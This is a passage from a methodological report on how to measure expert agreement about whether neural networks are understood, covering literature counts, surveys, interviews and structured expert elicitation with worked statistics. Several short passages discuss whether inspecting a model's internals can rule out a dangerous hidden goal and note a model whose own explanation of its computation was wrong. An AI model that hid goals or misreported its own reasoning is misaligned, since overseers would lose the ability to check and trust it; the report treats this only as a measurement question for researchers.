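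The raters agreed on 10 of 12 decisions, or 83%. But each rater coded nine of the 12 as "none", so chance would have produced 59% agreement, and kappa is about 0.59. If real raters did no better on a trial batch of a hundred abstracts, the team would need to rewrite its definitions before starting.

### Why the climate method transfers badly

The first sentence of the abstract on verbs is a stock phrase of a kind common in published papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka begin their abstract with "The black box nature of deep neural networks poses a significant challenge", then describe a field that turns networks' computations into algorithms people can follow. A rater who accepted implicit endorsements, as Cook's raters did, could easily count this paper as evidence that nobody understands neural networks. The opening sentence is there to justify the research, and an author would have reason to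 write it whether researchers understood 1% of a network or 60%. Tol similarly complained that climate researchers customarily accept the consensus on matters peripheral to their own work. Telling raters to ignore such sentences solves most of the problem, but it also excludes many of the places where authors express a general opinion.

Papers also give a distorted picture of results if researchers publish successes more often than failures. Suppose researchers try to find the mechanism behind 200 behaviours and succeed with 60. If they publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will see 54 successes and 28 failures. The success rate will appear to be 66% when it is really 30%, and raters could not detect this from the published papers, however carefully they rated them. Commercial laboratories may add to the distortion by keeping a useful method secret or publishing only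 what suits them.

A deeper problem is that research on neural networks has no equivalent of "humans are causing global warming", a stable proposition that many climate papers addressed, at least by implication. Vickers and colleagues warn that a count may work poorly for a carefully worded statement, because that exact statement may not appear anywhere in the literature. Statement D is this kind of statement. Researchers normally report what they found in one model, and few have any reason to declare in an abstract how much of a frontier model's computation the whole field can explain.

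C and D also require different evidence. One sound experiment is enough to establish C, even if a hundred others fail elsewhere. A count of papers on C would therefore show nearly unanimous support, even if researchers could explain only a tiny fraction of what models do. Almost any paper about a single behaviour would count as taking no position on D. Someone could report "97% of papers with a position say neural networks can be explained" from the count for C and the opposite from the count for D, without misquoting either.

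Papers from different years are also hard to combine. The cause of recent warming did not change between 1991 and 2011, so it made sense to count papers from those years together, but what researchers can do with a neural network changes every few months. If a 2023 paper reports that most neurons cannot be described and a 2026 paper reports that most can, both may be right about their own methods and models. Averaging them would not measure agreement on any single question. Counting only papers from the last year or so would help, but in a small field this leaves few papers, many of which will come from the same few groups.

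### What a count could still establish

The method would work better as a catalogue than as a vote. For statement C, a team could list every behaviour with a published, confirmed mechanism, and record the size of the model, the strength of the intervention and whether an independent group has repeated the result. The list would show legislators whether the confirmed cases are mostly toy problems, and researchers which famous results no independent group has repeated, but it would not measure the share of researchers who agree with any claim.

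A count could also measure what researchers attempt. The team could report the share of papers that do each of three things: study a frontier model, test an explanation on unfamiliar inputs, or compare forecasts based on a model's internals with forecasts based only on its outputs. If few papers make the last comparison, confident statements about E in either direction have little published evidence behind them.

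Even if a random sample contains no papers that support D, it limits how common such papers could be. Suppose the team reads 500 randomly chosen papers and none supports D. If a share p of all the papers in the collection supported it, the chance that the sample would contain none of them would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.6%, so the team could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one paper in 160 supports D. A targeted search like Lynas's could then look for the exceptions. People who tell a parliament that researchers have solved the black-box problem could fairly be asked to cite a paper that says so.

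The most useful step to copy from Cook's study may be the last one, asking authors about their own papers. The team could send authors the coding sheet and ask what their papers showed about B to E, which would correct many of the raters' mistakes. It could also ask whether they would still make the same claim about today's models, but then it would be surveying their present opinions and would need to account for everyone who didn't reply.

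## Surveying researchers

Surveys can collect opinions that researchers never publish, and everyone can respond to the same statement at about the same time. But the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and respondents may interpret the question differently. Both problems affect the survey that comes closest to measuring how well researchers think neural networks are understood.

### The closest existing measurement

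In October 2023, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and her co-authors emailed a survey to people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied. Most questions were about when AI would reach various milestones and how it would affect society, but a random subset of respondents also received one about interpretability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports the results.

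The 912 respondents chose among five levels of probability to say whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" would be able to know the true reasons for a system's particular choice. A note explained that "true reasons" meant that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process" in a way people can understand, not that "the decision itself is correct".

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
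|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

Only 20% of respondents gave the idea better than even odds, and a quarter of the rest chose even odds. If each answer is counted as the middle of its range, the average probability is about 36%.

The respondents were forecasting what users would be able to learn five years later from an AI's own explanations, which is different from what researchers can find out by examining it. Their answers therefore don't show that four in five AI researchers think nobody understands neural networks. For example, researchers worked out how one model adds numbers even though the model's own explanation, that it carried the digits, was wrong. That case supports statement C but counts as a failure by the standard of this question, so a respondent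 could consistently accept C and answer "very unlikely".

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The median answer was an even chance, compared with "unlikely" for 2028. The 2028 question was about *typical* systems, however, so it is hard to say how much of the difference reflects expected progress.

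### Surveys that come nearer

Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether researchers think statements B to F are true today, though two later surveys are about explaining present systems.

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) reports a survey of 138 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 133 considered research on interpreting and analysing models important. Most thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Researchers could consider this work important without thinking it has succeeded, for example because they think nobody understands neural networks.

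The people most involved in this research were the most critical of it. The paper suggests that they judge the field by its average paper, while outsiders read only the best-known ones. This would also help explain why specialists were less enthusiastic than others about Cammarata's essay.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. Fifteen said they had trouble knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight either had not tested whether their explanations matched what the model did or had assumed that they did. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Some respondents must therefore have found the methods helpful despite having trouble knowing how to check the quality of the explanations.

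The sample is tiny, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. About 70% of the sample had used *feature attribution*, which scores how much each feature (a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel) contributed to the output. Most of these methods reveal little about a network's internal mechanisms, so even a large survey of their users would not settle B to F.

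### What silence can hide

Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses and received replies from 15%. Their results could therefore have *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not.

Suppose a share r of the people invited reply, and a share p of those who reply agree with a statement. If a share q of the others would have agreed, the true share is

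rp + (1 − r)q.

The share of non-respondents who agree, q, is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who agree, the true share must lie between rp and rp + 1 − r. If 15% of people reply and 80% of them agree, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 97%. The width of this range, 85 percentage points, depends only on the response rate, so inviting more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger share reply. For the 20% who gave better than even odds for 2028, the limits are 3% and 88%.

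These limits assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, which is more cautious than most purposes require. A more useful approach is to work out how strongly opinion would have to affect the decision to reply to change the conclusion. If 80% of respondents agree, four agree for every one who disagrees. If people who agreed were twice as likely to reply as people who disagreed, the true ratio would be two to one, or 67% agreement. They would have to be four times as likely to reply for the true share to fall to half.

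Grace and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Compared with the average person invited, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. These gaps are all much smaller than a factor of four, though opinion could affect the likelihood of replying more than any of these characteristics.

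To reduce bias, the team described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, so that people would have little reason to accept or decline because of their views. It also offered everyone $50, which had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners did not dominate the sample. The team reported no sign of bias large enough to change the results much.

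That conclusion is reasonable for the questions the team checked, about when AI would outperform people and whether the outcome would be good, but it is less reassuring about interpretability. People in industry and highly cited researchers were among the least likely to reply, and they include many of those who have seen the internals of the most capable models. If their opinions differ from other people's, weighting the replies can correct for how few of them replied, but not for bias in which of them replied, such as when a laboratory's optimists reply and its pessimists don't.

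### Two questions that should have had one answer

The team also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions. The groups were otherwise alike, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from how the questions were asked, which is called a *framing effect*.

One group forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates should have been close, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

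The comparison is imperfect because only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed others on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work. Still, a journalist could have reported either date as what AI researchers expect.

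An even smaller change, in how people were asked to give their forecasts, had a large effect. Some people gave the number of years until an event had a 50% chance of happening, while others gave its probability after 10, 20 or 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. However, adding an example about biased AI to a definition of safety research made no significant difference to how much priority people thought the research deserved. Organisers cannot reliably guess which changes will affect the answers, so they have to test each wording.

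All 912 respondents saw the same version of the question about 2028, so we can't tell how they would have answered if the wording had been "researchers" instead of "users".

### Ten seconds and a colleague's name

Peter Vickers and his collaborators addressed both problems by making their survey as short as possible. Their 2023 survey on whether a virus causes COVID-19 had one statement and five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

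At nearly all of the 30 institutions, in 12 countries, a local philosopher or social scientist emailed the scientists there individually. Each scientist received a personal link that worked for only one vote, and the organisers deleted the links after four weeks so that nobody could later find out who had taken part. Of the 20,085 people invited, 6,807 (33.9%) replied. Vickers and colleagues compare this with response rates of 7% for a recent survey on research integrity and 25% for the leading survey on climate change.

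Even with a response rate of 33.9%, the 93.2% agreement among those who replied means that agreement among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 32% to 98%, depending on what the others think. The order of the replies gives a clue. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 replies and 93.2% overall, so only about 89% of the remaining 2,302 agreed. If the people who never replied resembled these late repliers, the true figure would be about 91%. A later survey of astrobiologists showed a similar drop, from 88.8% after three days to 86.5% at the end. Late repliers may not resemble people who never reply, but they are probably a better guide than early ones.

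The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists. Linköping University (2025), one of its members, reported that the organisers were still looking for money to make it permanent.

Asking people whether they agree with a single statement doesn't reveal why some disagree. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents disagreed because they thought nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, or because they enjoyed being contrary. One respondent explained that a virus had triggered COVID-19 but that many things caused it, including lifestyle and other illnesses. This person accepted the ordinary facts about the virus but objected to the word "caused".

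### Is grass green?

An earlier trial had failed completely because of such objections. In June 2022, Vickers asked scientists at his university, Durham, whether they agreed that colours don't exist in the external world and are only a way people represent it. He told Coda Story that he had expected a consensus because, according to textbooks, grass isn't really green and only reflects light of a certain wavelength.

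Vickers's colleagues argued about the statement instead. Some said that colour is one of grass's objective properties. Others said that only the light exists physically, and that "green" is what people see when molecules reflect wavelengths of 520 to 570 nanometres. The answers were nearly worthless as data, but the number of replies encouraged Vickers to try again with a more straightforward statement.

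The people in this argument disagreed about what it means for a colour to exist, but apparently not about the physics. The survey item "Neural networks are understood" would fail in the same way, as it did with Ines and Karl, because researchers could agree on the facts and still disagree about what "understood" means.

The Durham trial's failure was visible because people wrote back to argue. A tick-box form might have hidden the problem behind a tidy percentage. This is roughly what happened in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey that asked whether a model trained only on text could ever "understand" language in some non-trivial sense. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Many complained that this made the questions harder, but no more than 5% called any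 question ill-posed. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that such a model could understand language.

Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. The survey can't show whether American and European researchers expected different things of language models or meant different things by "understand". A vote on whether people understand neural networks could split just as evenly and be hard to interpret for the same reason.

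### What researchers think other researchers think

Michael and colleagues called their survey the NLP Community Metasurvey because it also asked people to predict one another's answers. They ran it in May and June 2022 among people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 (about 5%) completed it.

Respondents chose one of four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option. They could also say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough or that they preferred not to answer. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of the field would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on).

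| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

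The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Many researchers seem to have mistaken a prominent opinion for a common one. A claim that "the field believes" in scaling may therefore reflect only what researchers think their colleagues believe.

Part of the gap may come from guessing. Respondents who chose among the five ranges at random would predict 50% on average. If half of the respondents had known the answer on scaling and the other half had guessed, the average prediction would have been 30%. The actual average was 47%, so most respondents may have been guessing rather than sharing a false belief, but in either case one researcher's estimate of what the rest think would be unreliable.

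Researchers apparently did underestimate how many of their colleagues were critical of work on explainable models. Their average estimate was 36%, and the correct answer was 50%. Guessing can't explain this error, because it would have pulled the average towards 50%. It is less clear what the critics objected to. One respondent pointed out that "on the wrong track" might mean asking the wrong questions or finding the wrong answers.

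More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. Those who felt completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, while those who felt only slightly confident were off by 18.5. A journalist who hears from a very confident researcher that "everyone in the field knows" something should probably not give that confidence any weight.

### What interviews add

Unlike a survey form, an interview allows follow-up questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities.

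The interviewers asked whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use. Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them. One reason was that a company short of computing power would gain more from using it for research than from selling it to customers. A start-up founder made the opposing point that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion a year and need revenue to show investors. Tick-box questions would have shown that people disagreed, but not that they disagreed about whether computing power or money would be scarcer.

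Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. This doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers agree, because people who write about a danger are more likely than others to think it serious. The team asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which broadens the range of opinions but doesn't make the sample representative.

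Counts of how many participants made an argument are also easy to misread. Twelve participants mentioned that keeping a model private would preserve a company's advantage over competitors, but the other 13 may well have agreed without mentioning it.

For interpretability, interviews would be most useful before a survey. Organisers could ask a dozen researchers to think aloud while answering a draft and to say what evidence would change their minds. If one person reads "most of the computation" as most of the weights and another as most of the performance, the organisers can fix the wording before sending the survey to a thousand people. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with researchers and students.

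### A questionnaire for the six statements

The sampling frame, the list from which a study draws its sample, could start with everyone who has reported an experiment on the internals of a trained network in the previous two years, whether or not in a journal. A random sample of other authors from machine-learning conferences would provide a comparison. The organisers should report results for the two groups separately, for the reasons given in the section on who counts as an expert.

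Vickers's method could help reach company researchers, although his own survey left them out. A colleague in each laboratory could send the invitations, but an outside organisation would need to collect the answers so that no employer could see them.

The questionnaire should name one model and one date, because "frontier model" refers to different models every few months. It should also say that "researchers" includes the developer's staff with full access to the model. Each respondent would see one version of each statement, chosen at random.

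| Statement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model's developers know its architecture and how they trained it. | The same, as a baseline |
| B | For most of the model's neurons, researchers could write a description that accurately predicts when the neuron is active on new text. | The same, with "features that researchers have extracted" in place of "neurons" |
| C | For at least ten behaviours of large language models, researchers have found the mechanism and confirmed it by intervention. | The same, adding "without pushing any activation beyond its normal range" |
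| D | If researchers' best account replaced the model's computation, it would keep at least half of the model's advantage over random guessing. | If researchers' best account replaced the model's computation, it would match a model trained with at least half as much computing power. |
| E | People who inspect the model's internals can predict its behaviour in untested situations better than people who see only its outputs. | The same, adding "including situations designed to defeat its safeguards" |
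| F | By inspecting the model's internals, researchers can establish that it has no dangerous hidden goal. | No existing way of inspecting the model's internals can establish that it has no dangerous hidden goal. |

The two versions of D would show whether the choice of scale matters as much to researchers' answers as it did in the dispute over Cammarata's essay. The two versions of F are opposites, so the share who agree with one should match the share who disagree with the other. If 70% agreed with both, many respondents would be agreeing with whatever they read.

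Respondents could answer "true", "probably true", "probably false" or "false". They would also need three other options: "nobody knows yet", "I don't know enough to say" and "the statement is unclear". The first two of these would separate researchers who think the question is open from those who have never looked into it. Half of the respondents should see the four main answers in reverse order, since people may tend to pick whichever comes first.

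A randomly chosen tenth of the respondents could be shown the statement "neural networks are well understood" before the six precise statements. Their answers would show how much people who agree on the precise statements differ on the loose one. Everyone could finish by predicting what percentage of respondents would call each statement true or probably true.

Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 interpretability researchers and 400 reply. With 200 people seeing each version, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points. The survey would detect a framing effect as large as the one between tasks and occupations, but it could miss a small one.

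The 600 people who didn't reply matter more. If 80% of the 400 agreed with a statement, the limits on the true share would be 32% and 92%. The organisers could then choose 100 of the 600 at random and pursue them by telephone, with a larger payment and only the six statements to answer. Suppose 70 of these people respond and 42 of them agree. Between 42 and 72 of the 100 must then agree, depending on the 30 who still haven't answered. Applying those shares to all 600 narrows the limits to

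0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.42 ≈ 57% and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.72 ≈ 75%,

before allowing for chance in the choice of the 100. Those hundred calls would do more to narrow the limits than inviting another thousand people by email.

The report should break down the results by employer, training, approach to the subject, and whether respondents have worked on the internals of an unreleased model. Barez and colleagues identify six approaches, including *ambitious*, *pragmatic* and *developmental* interpretability. Readers would want to know if only the respondents who chose the ambitious approach called D true.

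Results for small groups are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way in a group of 50. They can also compromise anonymity. Vickers and colleagues left out any combination of field and institution with fewer than ten scientists, because a unanimous vote would have revealed how each person had voted. The field of interpretability is so small that an employer, a doctoral supervisor and a research approach might together identify one person. The organisers should therefore publish results for one characteristic at a time and keep the combinations private.

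## Structured expert elicitation

A structured expert elicitation questions perhaps a dozen people at length, whereas a survey takes a few minutes from each of several hundred. Panel members record their estimates, their uncertainty and their reasons, and the organisers decide in advance how to combine the answers.

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, says in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that the aim is to learn the range of responsible expert judgement. He says organisers should include every major school of thought, however few people belong to it. An elicitation therefore can't show what share of a field holds a view.

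The advantage of an elicitation is precision. If two researchers both tick "probably false" for statement D, one might think that the best account captures 40% of a model's computation and the other 0.01%. The word "probably" is also imprecise. In an exercise Morgan describes, senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that they would call "likely" varied between advisers by a factor of about 10,000, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

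### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

People in a group tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The three best-known procedures for running a panel each handle this tendency differently.

The *Delphi method*, the oldest of them, keeps the experts apart:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, without names and preferably with the reasons behind them.
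3. The experts revise their answers.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is over.

Because the answers are anonymous, experts can't defer to a famous colleague. But Hanea, Burgman and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and that experts who never talk to one another have trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

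The *IDEA protocol* adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. *Investigate*: Each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate.
2. *Discuss*: The experts see one another's estimates and discuss the differences with a facilitator.
3. *Estimate*: Each expert gives a second estimate, anonymously.
4. *Aggregate*: The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

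An expert may feel pressure during the discussion but can ignore it when giving the second estimate, and nobody has to agree with anybody.

The Sheffield framework, or *SHELF*, which the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed, does ask for agreement:

1. The experts read a summary of the evidence and write down their judgements privately.
2. The facilitator shows everyone the judgements as probability curves.
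3. The experts discuss why the curves differ.
4. They agree on the curve that a *rational impartial observer* would draw after hearing the whole discussion.
5. The facilitator points out what this curve implies, and the group adjusts it if the implications look wrong.

The imaginary observer makes agreement easier because experts can accept the final curve as a fair summary without giving up their own opinions. Private judgements at the start prevent the first speaker from setting everyone's starting point. A forceful member can still influence the final curve, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

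SHELF suits a government department that needs a single probability distribution for a calculation. It would be a poor way to study agreement about neural networks, because the procedure produces the agreement. IDEA seems the best of the three for that purpose, because interpretability researchers need to discuss what "most of the computation" means before they estimate it, and the organisers want to see any disagreement that remains after the discussion.

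Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants forecast events such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Most participants' average accuracy improved after discussion, and those who commented and shared sources most were the most accurate. No control group revised its forecasts without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) also found that discussion removed ambiguity and improved estimates, and that a group's pooled judgement was nearly always better than its individual members' judgements.

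### Getting an honest range

Most people give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in total, in which true answers fell outside people's ranges far more often than they should have. Physicists do this too. For over two decades, the published uncertainty around the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's accepted value.

Morgan illustrates a remedy with the example of a colleague who often drives to the airport. Morgan asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan then asks about the shortest time and leaves the best estimate until last, because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it.

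An interviewer could do the same with a researcher who says that good descriptions exist for at most 30% of a model's features. The interviewer could ask whether any group has ever reported more, and whether the researcher would be astonished to read 50% in next month's paper. Morgan also likes to bring a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can mention results that the expert may have overlooked. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often they know it and explain why it isn't trustworthy, which may be more useful to the organisers than the estimate.

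### Cooke's classical model

None of this shows how much to trust each panel member. In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the *classical model*, which tests the members and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke sets out the mathematics in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

The experts answer two kinds of question. *Target questions* are the ones the organisers want answered. *Seed questions* come from the same field, but the organisers already know the answers or soon will, and the experts don't. Trivia questions are not suitable as seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and that their results on them don't predict how well they answer questions in their own field.

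For every question, each expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% *quantiles*. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, and the expert has in effect given them the probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

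Once the answers to n seeds are known, the organisers work out the share of true values that fell in each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). They measure the mismatch between s and p by

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where an empty interval adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2nI(s,p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how much mismatch chance produces. The *calibration score* is the probability of a mismatch at least this large by chance:

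C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2nI(s,p)).

Suppose there are ten seeds. Expert 1's true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the four intervals, so two of the ten are outside the expert's 90% ranges. Then

2nI(s,p) = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. Expert 2's fall 4, 1, 1, 4, with eight outside the ranges:

2nI(s,p) = 20 × [0.8 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.45)] ≈ 27.3.

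Expert 2's score is about 0.000005. Bad luck could hardly explain a result like this, so expert 2's ranges must be far too narrow.

With ten seed questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, with five above the expert's medians and five below, would score only 0.55, because about one in ten true values should fall outside the ranges.

The second score rewards precision. An expert who says that a percentage lies somewhere between 3 and 90 may be well calibrated but isn't much help. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If interval i takes up a share rᵢ of that range, the expert's *information score* for the question is

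Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ).

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. Expert 1 gives the quantiles 20, 40 and 70, and scores 0.39. Expert 2 gives 35, 40 and 47, and scores 1.61. The organisers average each expert's scores over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, or is zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off α. The cut-off is there so that, in the long run, experts get the highest expected weight by stating what they really believe. The organisers choose the α that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

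The table adds a third expert and assumes that the scores above are the first two experts' averages across the seeds. Only expert 2 scores below the cut-off.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 2 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.61 | 0.000008 | 0% |
| 3 | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 63% |

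Expert 3 gets more weight than expert 1 because expert 3 is twice as informative and nearly as well calibrated. Expert 2 is the most informative of the three but gets no extra weight for it. Calibration scores usually differ between experts by factors of thousands or more, and information scores by a factor of about three, so information scores matter only among experts who are reasonably well calibrated.

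Finally, the organisers take the weighted average of the experts' probability curves. They shouldn't average the quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong.

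### Nine experts on the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke describe an elicitation on the damage that ship-borne invasive species have done to the Great Lakes. Nobody can measure what fishing there would be worth if ocean-going ships had never arrived, so researchers asked nine specialists to estimate it. The 13 seed questions included the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, a figure that government agencies had not yet published.

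All nine experts were well qualified, but their calibration scores ranged from less than two billionths to 0.45. The expert with the lowest calibration score had the highest information score. Only two experts received any weight. Their combined answer scored 0.93 for calibration on the seed questions, while an equal-weight combination of all nine scored 0.04. The two combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

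Two people therefore determined the published result. This may be a sensible way to estimate damage to fishing, but it would be a strange way to measure consensus. Anyone who reports the result of an elicitation on neural networks would have to make clear whether they were measuring expert consensus or using expert judgment to estimate how well the networks are understood.

### Do performance weights work?

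Experts seldom judge their own uncertainty well. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 to 2019 that used the classical model, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

The fairest available test of the weights is to set them with some of the seed questions and score the combined answer on the rest. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on calibration times information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about one in five million.

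The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out seed questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Perfect calibration would give an average of 0.5, so both scores are acceptable, but someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence has little reason to prefer performance weights.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The crudest method, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of the equal-weight curve and 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted curve. Equal weights therefore had errors only about 1.13 times as large as performance weights, even though the organisers had set the performance weights using the same seeds. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging whole curves.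 In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both combined curves were close to 200.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help significantly because reliable measures of expertise are hard to construct. Cooke (2015) replied by pointing to the large amount of public data on how experts have performed.

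An expert's score might be mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If scores were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck would have produced two or three such studies. They estimate that luck alone could explain the scores in about a fifth of panels.

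However, the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. The method may do well on average even if the choice of which experts receive weight in a particular study is close to arbitrary.

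Easier substitutes for seed questions work badly. Colson and Cooke report that experts' ratings of one another correlate with experience and publications but not with performance, and that weighting experts by citations can produce poorly calibrated answers. Organisers who can't find good seed questions should probably weight experts equally.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability. It also reports that almost none of the usual advice on running an elicitation has much evidence behind it.

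### When not to ask experts

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan's main condition for using elicitation is that somebody has *predictive* expertise on the question. People can know a great deal about a subject without being able to forecast anything about it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals or societies behave. Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to research, though it is justified when a decision can't wait for the research.

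He generally prefers to show each expert's curve separately. If experts hold very different theories, the combined curve may represent nobody's opinion. Suppose half of a panel thinks the best account of a model captures about 0.01% of it, and the other half thinks about 50%. The combined median will lie between those figures, where hardly anyone on the panel expects the answer to be.

Colson and Cooke add that the ideal question for experts is about something measurable in principle but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. They see no need to ask experts about something anyone can observe, and no point in asking where no relevant science exists, as with the behaviour of a god.

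By these standards, statement A doesn't need a panel, because the developer's staff can look up the architecture. Reading the experiments is enough to tell whether C is true of *some* behaviours, but a panel could usefully estimate the share of behaviours for which researchers could find a mechanism. D is close to ideal for a panel, since researchers know how to run the test but nobody has run it on a whole frontier model. E is suitable only until somebody does the experiment.

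F may fail Morgan's condition. No one has a record of correctly certifying that frontier models lack dangerous goals, because no one knows which models lack them. A panel can estimate how well inspectors would find goals that researchers had planted, but there may be no predictive experts on whether this resembles finding a goal that arose by accident.

### Elicitations about AI

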